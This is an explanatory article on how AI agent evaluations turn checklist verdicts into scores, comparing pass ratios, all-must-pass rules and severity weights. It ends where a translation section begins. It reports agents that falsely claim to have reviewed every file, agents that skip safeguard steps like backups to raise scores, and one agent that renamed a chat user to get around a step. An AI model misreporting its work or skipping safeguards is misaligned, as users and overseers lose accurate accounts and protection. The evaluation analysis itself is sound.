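# Turning checklist verdicts into one score: pass ratios, all-must-pass rules, severity weights and gates

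## From a task instruction to a single score

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by running commands, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. One task may have a dozen requirements, and an agent often meets only some of them. Evaluators therefore grade many agents against a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, or items, for one piece of work. Many papers call the checklist a rubric and its items criteria. A judge, which may be a person, a program or a second language model, gives each item a verdict of pass or fail. A formula called the aggregation rule then turns all the verdicts on one attempt into one score.

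Aggregation rules differ most in how they score an attempt that is good in most respects but bad in one that matters. The pass ratio, the simplest rule, is the share of items passed. The all-must-pass rule counts an attempt as a success only if every item passes. Severity weights make some items count for more than others in an average. A gate sets the score to zero, or fails the attempt, when a critical item fails. An item is critical if failing it makes the work unusable or harmful, whatever else the agent did well.

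### Splitting the instruction into items

In a worked example from *FinFIRST*, a set of 123 financial search tasks (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), an agent must calculate Meta's 2025 advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a percentage of all US social media advertising revenue, to two decimal places. Finance experts split this task into seven checklist items. The agent must find Meta's official filings, find the industry report with the market total, extract Meta's four quarterly figures, extract the market total, add up the quarters, divide correctly, and report 72.45% with the right precision and unit. The experts include an item only if the question requires it, the reference material supports it, and a judge can assess it without unstated assumptions.

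How finely to divide a task into checklist items is partly a matter of taste, and it affects the score. Here the four quarterly figures make up one item. If the experts had written four, the list would have ten items, and an agent that got only those figures right would pass four in ten instead of one in seven. A task can also be divided too finely. In *DolphinBench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, a task may call for an email with certain content to a certain person. If the recipient and the content were checked independently, an agent could pass both items by sending one email to the right person with the wrong content and another with the right content to the wrong person, so the benchmark requires a single email to satisfy both.

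Writing checklists by hand is slow. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, had a language model write them from the task instruction and the benchmark's own test program. Each item had to include a word-for-word quotation from the instruction, a script rejected any item whose quotation did not appear there, and the researchers froze the list before the model saw any attempt. This keeps out invented requirements but does not capture unstated ones, which can matter a great deal. For example, a client who orders a deletion may not think to mention a backup. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, includes unstated requirements and labels each checklist item as either explicit in the request or reasonably implied by it.

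### Giving the verdicts

A program can check some items without judgement, such as whether the agent called a required tool or whether a date or an identifier matches. *DolphinBench* uses programs for these items and a language model for questions of meaning, such as whether an email conveys a particular decision. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly recommends using code where possible, a model where necessary, and people sparingly, as a check.

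Splitting a broad question helps when the judge is a model, because a question like "is this work correct?" mixes several things and the judge tends to base its verdict on whichever stands out. The measured gain can be modest. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a judge of coding agents reached 75.2% to 76.4% accuracy with any one of three narrow questions and 78.3% with all three together. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, give the judge each item in a separate call so that a good impression from one item does not affect the verdict on the next.

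The judge also needs evidence other than the agent's word. *Claw-Eval* (2026) bases its verdicts on execution traces, service logs and snapshots of the environment, and excludes the agent's own report. Where the log does not settle an item, Qin, Yin and Wang let the judge abstain and drop the item from the calculation. With six passes, one fail and three abstentions, the score is 6/7, or 86%, whereas counting the abstentions as failures would give 60%. Rao and Callison-Burch leave the treatment of such cases to the user. The choice matters when the agent skips a step. If the log shows no trace of a backup, one judge may record a failure and another may abstain for lack of evidence. If abstentions are dropped, the second judge's score does not reflect the missing backup.

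### Work left out and work done badly

An agent can fail a checklist item by doing the work badly, as with a wrong total or a broken link, or by omitting a required step or output, often without saying so. Both failures get the same verdict, but *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of reward signals for coding agents, treats omission as a separate class of fault. Its verification scale gives the lowest grade to an agent that verified nothing but claims it did.

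Such claims are common. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, ran twelve models on file-review tasks small enough to fit in each model's context window. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. Of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed complete coverage in 52.8% and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read something from every file. The final report is therefore poor evidence of what the agent did, and a judge who relies on it will pass items that should fail.

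Judges also have more trouble detecting omissions than bad text, even when they have the source material, because an omission leaves nothing in the work to point at. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on clinical notes of the kind AI systems draft from consultations. They paired each flawed note with a version without the flaw and measured how often a model judge scored the flawed one lower. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered text, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact. Rewording the question and taking votes did not make detection usable. Listing the facts and then checking each against the note worked better, but the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, at a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

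Checklists are useful for catching omissions, because an item such as "the agent made a backup" requires the grader to check whether the agent did that step. They catch only the omissions that someone thought to list. A missed step on the list gets a verdict of 0, and the aggregation rule determines how much that 0 affects the final score.

### From verdicts to a score

An engineer repairing an agent can read the verdicts one by one, but other uses need a single score. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ranks ten commercial research products by the share of items passed. Companies need a threshold for releases. Anthropic describes automated tests that run on every change to an agent before launch, and expects a pass rate near 100% on tasks the agent already handles. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model toward whatever earns more reward, and Rao and Callison-Burch use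 checklist scores as the reward. These uses place different demands on the score, since a release decision is a yes or a no, while a reward has to differ between attempts to show which one to prefer.

Let the checklist have k items. Write vᵢ for the verdict on item i, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and wᵢ for its weight, a positive number. The four rules are then:

| Rule | Score of one attempt |
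|---|---|
| Pass ratio | (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ) / k |
| All-must-pass | v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ |
| Severity weights | (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ) |
| Gate | g × (pass ratio or weighted average), where g is the product of the verdicts on the critical items |

The all-must-pass score is the product of the verdicts, each 0 or 1, so a single fail makes it 0. The pass ratio is a weighted average with equal weights, and the all-must-pass rule is a gate in which every item is critical. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which items to treat differently, and whether giving them a larger weight is enough.

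### Pooling items or averaging tasks

Each formula scores one attempt at one task, so a benchmark must combine results across many tasks. Pooling takes the share of items passed across all tasks, as *INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) does. Per-task averaging scores each task and then averages the scores, so every task counts equally.

Suppose an agent attempts three tasks, with checklists of 40, 5 and 5 items. It passes 36 items on the long checklist and one on each short checklist. Pooling all the items gives a score of 38/50, or 76%. Scoring each task separately gives 90%, 20% and 20%, which average 43%. The pooled score is high despite poor results on two of the three tasks because the long checklist supplies four fifths of the items.

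In practice, the gap between the pooled pass rate and the per-task average can be tiny. In *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report an agent that passed 416 of 507 items over 40 research tasks. Its pooled pass rate was 82.1%, and its per-task average was 81.59%. Their checklists had 8 to 17 items. Luan and colleagues' checklists had a wider range, 6 to 47 items, but on their final item set the choice between the two figures changed no published product's score by a full percentage point and didn't change the order. The two figures differ only when scores rise or fall with the length of the checklist. That could easily happen in *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents, where tasks that span several apps have the longest lists. If an agent does worse on those tasks, pooling will lower its score.

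The all-must-pass rule and the gate both apply to a whole attempt, so a benchmark that uses either one has to score each task before averaging across tasks.

### Two attempts at one migration

Take an agent with instructions to move a company's customer records to a new database and delete the old ones. The instructions require a backup, which the agent must verify before it deletes anything. The checklist has ten items, and two attempts receive these verdicts:

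| Item | Severity | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Verified backup exists before any record is deleted | Critical | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Every record is in the new database | Major | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Links between tables are intact | Major | 1 | 1 |
| 4. The company's application runs on the new database | Major | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Migration script is in the named folder | Minor | 1 | 1 |
| 6. Script has explanatory comments | Minor | 1 | 0 |
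| 7. Log file uses the requested format | Minor | 1 | 0 |
| 8. Old configuration entry is gone | Minor | 1 | 1 |
| 9. Summary gives the number of records per table | Minor | 1 | 1 |
| 10. Summary fits on one page | Minor | 1 | 0 |

Attempt A skips only the backup and passes the other nine checklist items, so its pass ratio is 90%. Attempt B misses three minor items, so its pass ratio is 70%.

The example is invented, but its proportions are plausible. *Claw-Eval* averages 7.2 items per task and *iOSWorld* 8.4. In *DuMateBench* (2026), a benchmark of office-style workflows, more than half of the 1,257 checks test whether an output exists in the right place or has a valid format.

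Skipping the backup seems to be a fault in A even though all the records arrived, because the instructions demanded a backup and a judge who looks only at the finished database cannot tell whether the migration was safe or merely lucky. *trajectory-judge* (2026), which concerns customer-support agents, likewise treats a skipped precondition, such as a refund without an eligibility check, as a fault even if the final answer is correct. Anthropic, by contrast, advises evaluators to grade what an agent produced and not the path it took, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee.

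### Compensation

A's 90% is an example of compensation, in which credit from other items makes up for a failed one. Under the pass ratio, comments in the script and a tidy summary each offset the missing backup, although neither affects whether the company could recover its records.

Research on human decisions has long made this distinction. The usual model of how people judge an option with several attributes was a weighted sum, in which strength on one attribute makes up for weakness on another. In 1970 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn compared this linear model with two noncompensatory ones: the conjunctive model, in which an option must meet a minimum on every attribute, and the disjunctive model, in which one outstanding attribute is enough. He found that these two models fitted certain decision data better. Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*,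 adds that Einhorn showed the conjunctive model to be more appropriate when wrongly accepting an option has serious consequences. Ogilvie also notes that linear models had approximated human judgement well in many situations, so Einhorn's result doesn't show that averaging is wrong in general.

The pass ratio and severity weights are compensatory rules, and the all-must-pass rule is conjunctive. A gate is conjunctive for the critical items and, if an average follows it, compensatory for the rest. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, apply these older terms to AI checklists and warn of ones where "failing a core criterion is cheaply compensated by credit elsewhere". Severity weights can increase the credit lost for failing a critical item, but an attempt that fails it can still collect credit from the other items as long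 as they carry any weight.

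## The case for the pass ratio

The pass ratio lets passed checks make up for failed ones, but it is still a common way to score agents. *The Agent's First Day* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, scores each task by the share of checkpoints the agent completes, then averages over tasks. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), which tests personal assistants on long-running tasks, uses a weighted ratio to give agents credit for partial competence. The case for the ratio arose because graders could not agree on how well a model had followed an instruction.

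### The original ratio

In 2024 evaluators often gave a response one overall grade, or picked the better of two responses. Qin and colleagues objected that an overall grade does not explain what went wrong, and that graders struggle to agree when a response meets only part of an instruction. In *INFOBENCH* they proposed the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio (DRFR):

DRFR = Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ / Σᵢ mᵢ

This is the pass ratio pooled over all instructions, where mᵢ is the number of items for instruction i and rᵢⱼ is the verdict on its item j. The benchmark has 500 instructions and 2,250 items. The easier half averages 2.7 items per instruction, and the harder half averages 6.3.

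The pass ratio gives partial credit across items but not within them. One instruction, with a checklist of eight items, asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. If a single review runs to two sentences, the response fails the whole item on review length and gets 7/8, or 87.5%. If the response has no summary, it fails three items (that a summary exists, that it has two sentences, and that it captures the reviews) and gets 5/8, or 62.5%.

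To test the method, three experts graded five models' responses to 50 of the instructions, first with an overall grade from 1 to 5 and then item by item. For each pair of models, the researchers recorded which response an expert's scores favoured, or whether the two tied. They measured agreement between the experts with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.284 for the overall grades and 0.532 for the pass ratio.

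That is good evidence for checklists but weaker evidence for averaging, since an all-must-pass rule would use the same verdicts. The experts had also read every response once before grading the items, which may have helped them agree.

Qin and colleagues also tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as the judge of individual items. It matched the experts' majority verdict 89% of the time, against 84% for crowd workers, and cost $19, compared with $1,416 for the experts. Its verdicts were less reliable for comparing two models' responses to a single instruction. The result matched the experts' in only 59% of cases, although it reversed their preference in just 3%. The ratio was steadier across the whole benchmark. Switching to a newer version of GPT-4 as the judge lowered the scores of all six tested models by 4 to 6 points but didn't change their ranking.

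### Credit for unfinished work

Unfinished work is often worth something. One task in *iOSWorld* requires a phone agent to work out whose birthday is coming up, buy a gift within budget and reserve a table for dinner. One agent found the birthday and bought the gift but ran out of steps before making the reservation, and it scored 0.50. The user has a gift and can book a table in a minute or two. The all-must-pass rule would give this attempt a zero, the same score as an attempt that never opened an app.

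Results like this are common. When agents had both screenshots and a text description of each screen, the two ends of the range looked like this:

| Agent's model | Average share of items passed | Share of tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 29% | 10.5% |

*iOSWorld* concludes that leading agents satisfy most checklist items even on tasks they fail. Assuming that agents satisfied every item on the tasks they passed, the table implies that Opus satisfied about 60% of the items on the tasks it failed, and Qwen3.5 about 21%. So the conclusion holds for Opus, whose pass rate leaves out a good deal of completed work, but not for Qwen3.5, the weakest agent.

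The value of that work depends on whether the user can use the completed parts. In another *iOSWorld* task, an agent running GPT-5.4 correctly reported the fare and arrival time for a ride but stopped at the final "Request" button, so it scored 0.80 even though the user had no ride. The fare estimate was almost no use without the car, whereas a user who gets a gift but no dinner still has about half of what they wanted.

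### Telling weak agents apart

On hard tasks, weak agents rarely pass every item, so the all-must-pass rule gives them all scores near zero. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark of web agents, calls full success alone "too coarse" for its tasks and adds three measures of partial success. The ratio can also make it easier to see whether a change to an agent helped. In *iOSWorld*, giving Qwen3.5 purpose-built tools for each app raised its pass rate from 12.8% to 24.8% and its average share of items passed from 33% to 68%. The agent still fails three tasks in four, but it now passes most of the items on average, which the pass rate alone would not show.

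The ratio also uses more of the information in the verdicts. Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of passing each item on a ten-item checklist, another has a 75% chance, and the items are independent. Their expected pass ratios differ by five percentage points, and their expected full-pass rates, 10.7% and 5.6%, differ by about the same amount. But all-must-pass results vary much more from task to task, so an evaluator using that rule would need about four times as many tasks to tell the agents apart with the same confidence.

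This advantage nearly disappears for strong agents. If the two agents pass each item 98% and 96% of the time, the all-must-pass rule needs only about 11% more tasks than the ratio. The advantage also shrinks when items fail together, as they do when an agent opens the wrong file and gets everything after that wrong. Ten verdicts on such a task may carry little more information than one. The statistical case for the ratio therefore applies mainly to weak agents or very hard tasks.

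### A denser signal for training

In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. If every attempt gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that task.

Long checklists make this a serious problem for the all-must-pass rule. With 25 independent items and an 80% chance of passing each, a model passes all of them in about 0.4% of attempts. If training uses groups of eight attempts, about 97% of the groups will contain no full pass. Under the pass ratio, the eight scores will almost never all be the same. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) rank agents by full passes in *APEX-Agents*, but they grant that the share of items passed can be the more informative signal for training. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) uses that share as the reward on about 900 training tasks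 with 10 to 40 items each.

Direct comparisons have been less kind to the ratio. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions under three different rewards. They then measured how often the model met every item:

| Reward used in training | Responses that met every item |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 51.4% |
| Pass ratio | 53.6% |
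| Half pass ratio, half all-must-pass | 55.7% |
| All-must-pass | 58.1% |

The figure for the mixed reward is doubtful, because the three category scores behind it average 52.8%, which would put it below the pass ratio. The all-must-pass reward scored highest either way. He et al. suggest this is because that reward matches how they scored the final test, and because the pass ratio may add more noise from wrong verdicts on single items.

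*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) compares the pass ratio with an all-must-pass reward on three smaller models, using seven measures of instruction following. The all-must-pass reward did better in 15 of the 21 comparisons. Only part of this advantage comes from the reward matching how the tests are scored. The ratio directly rewards just one of the measures, the average share of *AdvancedIF* items passed, and on that measure the two rewards finished within 0.4 points of each other for all three models. With the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, training on the ratio became unstable and accuracy during training fell sharply. The paper attributes this to the ratio's ambiguity, since two very different responses can satisfy different items and earn the same reward.

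These results don't refute the argument about long checklists. Llama 4 Maverick already passed every item on a checklist about half the time before training, so an all-must-pass reward had plenty of successes to reinforce. The experiments also trained models to write responses, not to carry out long tasks as agents. The pass ratio should help most where full success is very rare at the start. Once a model succeeds fairly often, there is little evidence that the ratio is the better reward.

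### Adding a bonus for finishing

Some benchmarks combine the two rules. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built 175 tasks in a simulated software company and divided each into checkpoints, with more points for the more important ones. Their score for a task is:

Score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × F

F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An unfinished task can therefore never score above 50%. The aim is to reward progress while giving agents a strong reason to finish.

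The best agent tested, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%. Working backwards through the formula gives an average of 48.3% of the available points per task, and about 26% on the tasks it did not complete.

With one point per item, the formula gives Attempt A at the database migration, which skipped only the backup, 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. Attempt B, which missed three minor items, gets 35%, and a perfect attempt gets 100%. Each of the first nine items an agent completes adds five points, and the tenth adds 55. That is a good incentive to finish, but the bonus ignores which item is missing. An attempt that made the backup but let its summary run over one page would also get 45% if it passed everything else, and A still scores higher than B.

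### Which step it pays to skip

The main objection to the pass ratio is that it gives every item the same weight, 1/k, regardless of what the item protects. An agent short of time therefore scores highest by doing the quickest items first and skipping the slowest.

Suppose the backup takes an hour, each of the other nine items takes ten minutes, and the agent has 90 minutes. If it skips the backup, it can finish everything else and score 90%. If it makes the backup first, it has time for only three more items and scores 40%. Even if the agent doesn't reason this way, a developer who keeps whichever version has the highest ratio will tend to keep one that skips the backup, and so will a training process that uses the ratio as its reward.

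Under the pass ratio, skipping a step lowers the score more when other items depend on that step. Leaving the summary out of the hotel reviews made three of the eight items fail, because two other items depended on it. An agent that never moves the customer records will likewise fail the items on links between tables and on running the application. The steps an agent can skip with the least effect on the score are often safeguards, which exist only in case something goes wrong. If nothing does, an agent that skips the backup can still pass all nine other items, and the same is true of many approvals and final checks.

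It is less clear how often agents respond to this incentive. They do run out of steps. In *iOSWorld*, 51% of 422 failed runs by five leading models used all 50 allowed steps. Agents also avoid difficult steps. Xu and colleagues describe one that could not find the right person to question on the company's chat system, so it renamed another user to match. But that agent was stuck, and nothing suggests that it was considering its score. The objection is strongest as a warning about what will happen when developers select or train agents on the ratio for long enough.

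One partial remedy is to group the items before averaging. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* divides each task into checkpoints and each checkpoint into steps. One of its measures is the ordinary pass ratio, the share of all steps that are correct. Another averages the pass ratios of the checkpoints. If the backup were one checkpoint and the other nine migration items were another, Attempt A would get 90% on the first measure and 50% on the second. Grouping raises the backup's value from a tenth of the score to half without anyone assigning a weight, though another author might group the items differently.

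A defender of the ratio can reply that it is a diagnostic that measures how much the agent completed and should be read beside the list of failed items. Qin and colleagues sorted their items by type and found that all six models did best on content and style and worst on numerical and linguistic requirements, which gives a developer somewhere to start. *The Agent's First Day* attaches written feedback to each checkpoint. *iOSWorld* keeps the pass rate as its headline figure and uses the share of checklist items completed to sort failures. In 23% of failed runs the agent stopped early with at least two thirds of the checklist done, and in 26% it stopped early with less. The first kind of failure probably calls for a better check before stopping, and the second for help with the task itself.

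This is a good argument for using the ratio to repair agents, but a weak one where people use only the number. Even a careful reader has little reason to look further into a score of 90%, so the failed items need to appear next to it, as in "90%, no verified backup before deletion", which would be hard to mistake for a good result.

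## The case for requiring every item

The all-must-pass rule counts an attempt as a failure if any item is missing, because the user still has an unfinished task. When a user asks an agent for ten things and gets nine, someone has to find out which one is missing, which may mean checking all ten, and then do it or send the agent back. If the missing step is a backup and the agent has already deleted the old records, it may be too late to make one.

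The all-must-pass rule also makes the score depend less on how the checklist is written. An agent that got only Meta's four quarterly figures right gets zero whether those figures count as one item or four. Adding items that every agent passes doesn't change the score either. If the migration checklist had ten more of these, Attempt A, which skipped only the backup, would rise from 90% to 95% on the pass ratio but stay at zero under the all-must-pass rule.

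Requiring every item also gives an agent a reason not to skip the slowest step, as long as there is time for everything. An agent with time for the whole migration scores zero if it skips the backup. If time is too short, it scores zero whatever it does, so the rule gives it no reason to make the backup first.

### A score with a plain meaning

*APEX-Agents* is a good example of the all-must-pass rule in use. Its 480 tasks come from investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, who estimated that a professional would need just under two hours per task on average. One of the shorter tasks is to calculate a company's price-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using the share price from one file and the earnings from another.

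Vidgen and colleagues ran each agent eight times on every task and scored it by the share of runs that passed every item. This score estimates the chance that a single run on a random task from the benchmark delivers everything the task requires. The best agent in January 2026, which used Gemini 3 Flash, scored 24.0%. Its average pass ratio was 39.5%, which is harder to interpret because an agent could get that result by completing about two fifths of the tasks and passing no items on the rest, or by passing about two fifths of the items on every task and completing none.

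The agent passed every item in 24.0% of runs, some in 32.6%, and none in 40.3%, and it ran out of steps in the rest. The average implies that the partly successful runs passed about half their items. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that such work can be partially useful, but for a banker, half a valuation model probably has much less than half the value of a complete one.

A yes-or-no result also makes reliability easy to measure. The same agent passed 36.7% of the tasks in at least one of eight runs, but only 13.4% in all eight. Someone who plans to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know the second figure.

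### Keeping optional items off the list

The all-must-pass rule is defensible in *APEX-Agents* largely because the experts who wrote its checklists included only what a task needs to count as complete. The lists are short, with 1 to 10 items and an average of 4.06, and 171 of the 480 tasks have only one or two. On a one-item list, the pass ratio and the all-must-pass rule always give the same score.

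If an expert added an optional item to the checklist, such as a chart in a memo that needs only a correct valuation, a memo with the right valuation and no chart would score zero. Under the pass ratio, the missing chart would lower the score by only a fraction, so experts could be less careful about which items they included. By leaving out optional items, they decide what matters before scoring starts, so the formula doesn't need weights.

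Requiring every item has drawbacks. A list of must-haves cannot separate an adequate memo from an excellent one. Mistakes in the list also do more harm, because one faulty item can fail every agent on the task, just as one wrong verdict can fail a good attempt. Vidgen and colleagues had 96 tasks carried out from scratch by experts who had not worked on them. They found a minor problem with the prompt, checklist or metadata in 10% of these tasks, and made corrections across the whole benchmark.

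Scores also fall as lists get longer. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each item, independently of the others, will complete about 66% of tasks with four items and 35% of tasks with ten. This makes full-pass rates hard to compare between benchmarks whose tasks have different numbers of items.

### All-or-none measurement in health care

Health care had much the same argument twenty years ago. A common measure of the quality of care was the share of eligible patients who received each recommended treatment. Nolan and Berwick (2006), in a commentary in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, proposed instead measuring the share of patients who received every treatment they were eligible for, which they called all-or-none measurement.

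The share of treatments given can be much higher than the share of patients who get all of them. If a hospital gives each of six treatments to 90% of its patients, and the misses are independent, only 53% of patients get all six. Shwartz, Restuccia and Rosen (2015), in *Composite Measures of Health Care Provider Performance*, quote Nolan and Berwick's view that health care "should not be satisfied with partial credit or incomplete execution".

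Critics soon raised two objections, which Nolan and Berwick answered in *All-or-None Measurement of Health Care Quality*, a reply in the same journal that July. Van Matre imagined three diabetes patients and five elements of care. The first patient gets all five elements, the second almost all, and the third none, yet the second and third get the same score. Nolan and Berwick conceded that their example measure did not help compare those two. They had meant it to show the difference between the first patient and the second.

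Chelmowski objected that if the standard is a foot examination every 12 months, a patient who is a week late fails just like one who is years late. Nolan and Berwick replied that this happens whenever someone turns a length of time into a yes or a no, and that all-or-none measures work best for things that are naturally one or the other, such as whether a doctor prescribed a drug. This only partly answers the objection, because an average also records the late examination as a fail but lowers that patient's score by a fifth, whereas the all-or-none measure lowers it to zero.

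Clinicians also wrote in to complain that they were already trying as hard as they could. Nolan and Berwick replied that they were asking hospitals and other organisations to build systems that make complete care easy to deliver, rather than asking clinicians to try harder. They thought bundling the measures made flaws in those systems easier to see.

Weng, Hess and Lipner (2011) quantified Van Matre's objection by scoring 2,822 physicians on ten measures of diabetes care, once by the share of patients who met all ten and once by a weighted average. The all-or-none score was zero for 982 physicians (35%), but their weighted averages were spread over the whole range, and 132 of them were in the top half. The two methods gave similar results for the best physicians. Of the 282 in the top tenth on the all-or-none score, 263 were in the top fifth on the weighted average. The all-or-none score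 was also less reliable, at 0.78 against 0.91 for the weighted average. The all-or-none rule can therefore identify excellent performers, but it does little to distinguish among the rest when the standard is hard to meet.

The evidence that complete care leads to better results is mixed. *Component Measures*, from the US agency that runs Medicare (CMS), recommends all-or-none scoring especially where patients benefit only from the full set of steps. It cites research by Stulberg and colleagues (2010) on preventing infections after surgery. Patients had fewer infections where the all-or-none score was higher, but no individual measure was significantly linked to infections.

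Sepsis is a less encouraging case. Medicare's sepsis measure, SEP-1, credits a hospital only if staff complete every element of a set of treatments. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, a study of 590 patients, found that complete treatment was associated with lower mortality, but the association disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Staff missed elements more often when patients were very ill or hard to diagnose.

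That result is stronger evidence against this particular set of treatments than against the rule, since averaging the same elements would not make them more effective. But a bad element does more harm when every element is required. CIDRAP's *Study finds no link between CMS sepsis bundle, fewer deaths* reports concern that SEP-1 leads doctors to overuse broad-spectrum antibiotics. Shwartz and colleagues suggest limiting an all-or-none measure to a core set of treatments with the strongest evidence, which is close to what *APEX-Agents* does with its must-have items.

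### Choosing a restaurant

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) applied the all-must-pass rule to 100 everyday tasks based on requests people had made to AI assistants. It tested 12 models in five harnesses, the software that lets a model read files and take actions. A language model judged 90 of the tasks using checklists of 5 to 13 items, and programs checked the other ten.

In one task, the user wants a restaurant for Zainab and three friends that evening. The agent has to write a short note with one recommendation, the near-misses it ruled out, and "the exact files you used" for the decision on budget and timing. It has 180 files to work with, including emails, receipts, saved web pages and a group chat. One friend is allergic to shellfish and another to sesame. Zainab leaves work at 6:20 and has to be back online by 8:45, and the group doesn't want to spend more than usual.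 The files contain the following facts about the candidates:

| Restaurant | Relevant facts |
|---|---|
| Marlowe Bistro | Open according to a web page saved in May, but closed for a private event according to an email from that afternoon |
| Baan Thai, Bloomsbury | Uses shrimp paste in its curries and sesame oil in its dressing |
| Baan Thai, Battersea | Has a table at 7:15, but is too far away |
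| Cicoria | Costs £38 a head, which goes over the usual budget once service is added |
| Kesar Kitchen | Has confirmed a table for four at 7:15, knows about both allergies, and accepts a £20 voucher |

The right restaurant is Kesar Kitchen. The checklist has nine items, four on correctness and five on safety. The correctness items require a concise note recommending Kesar Kitchen, reasons for rejecting the near-misses, the names of the source files, and attention to both allergies. The safety items rule out harmful mistakes such as sending the group to a closed restaurant, recommending food that someone is allergic to, or repeating a friend's private family news.

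Across all models and harnesses, agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts. Only 152 attempts passed all nine items, a success rate of 28.6%. Another 331 failed only the item that required them to name their source files. Each of those had a pass ratio of 8/9, or 89%, but under the all-must-pass rule they got the same grade as a note that sent four people to a closed restaurant. Without the item on sources, 483 attempts would have passed, or 91%.

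### A technicality or a missing part of the answer

One reading is that a small item, the source item, decided the result. Nearly all the agents found the right restaurant among conflicting records, and in the 331 attempts they also respected the allergies, the budget and the time limit. The group could have relied on any of those notes to go to dinner. CMS warns that all-or-none scoring can give common but less important steps more influence than rare but important ones. That happened here, because agents failed the source item far more often than they chose the wrong restaurant.

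The other reading is that the user asked for the file names and didn't get them. They were one of three things the two-sentence request named for the note. The user also had good reason to ask which records the agent had relied on, because the folder held an old listing that showed Marlowe Bistro as open. Without the file names, the user would have to search through 180 files to check the recommendation.

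The second reading is right about the instruction, and a benchmark that measures whether agents do everything they are told should fail a note without sources. But the missing names did not make the note unusable or harmful, so the item is not critical. *APEX-Agents* allows any item that is necessary for a task to be complete. This is a less strict standard than being critical, and the source item would probably meet it.

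The item's wording makes the result harder to interpret. To pass, a note had to identify five particular sources: the group chat, Zainab's calendar, the record of past spending, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers. A note that identified three of them failed, as did one that identified none. In one failed attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 left out two of the five. Since the user asked only for the files behind the decision on budget and timing, some of the 331 may have answered the request reasonably and still failed the checklist.

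The harness also seems to matter. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts in Codex failed only on source naming, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. These numbers are small, but they suggest that many failures came from how the agent reported its work rather than how well it chose a restaurant. Source items appear in 77 of the benchmark's tasks, and the ranking of the harnesses changed when Koc and colleagues rescored the results without source items and items on outdated information.

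### Two attempts, two zeros

For the database migration, the all-must-pass rule gives a zero to both Attempt A, which skipped the backup, and Attempt B, which missed three minor items.

For A, that is a better result than 90%. The missing backup fails the run however many other items pass, and nobody had to mark it as important beforehand. *ShellBench* shows the same effect on a larger scale. Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness item, 2,589 (9.9%) failed a safety item, and the all-must-pass rule failed all of those.

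Zero is much too harsh for B, and a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell B from A. Any omission on the checklist reduces the score to zero, however serious or slight it is. Another *ShellBench* task required a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered, and agents failed that item in 422 of 531 attempts. A plan that never mentioned the pickup failed the item and scored zero, the same score as an answer that left out only a file name.

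If the migration checklist kept only the critical item and the three major ones, attempt A would still score zero and attempt B would score 100%, which is the order most users would want. But the client had also asked for a particular log format, and B's perfect score wouldn't show that the agent ignored it.

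## The case for severity weights

With severity weights, an evaluator can keep every item on the migration checklist and still count the backup for more. Suppose the critical item has a weight of 10, each major item 3 and each minor item 1, for a total of 10 + 9 + 6 = 25. The attempts then score as follows:

| | Attempt A (no backup) | Attempt B (three minor items missed) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass ratio | 90% | 70% |
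| All-must-pass | 0% | 0% |
| Severity weights | 15/25 = 60% | 22/25 = 88% |

B now comes out ahead, and it still loses 12 points for what it left out.

A weighted average gives credit for unfinished work, as the pass ratio does, but also lets important items count for more. An evaluator who uses the pass ratio is still making a judgement about importance, because it gives every item equal weight. Few clients would choose to count a verified backup the same as a one-page summary.

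Weights also make optional items less of a problem, because an expert can give a low weight to an item like the chart in a valuation memo.

### Weighted errors in translation

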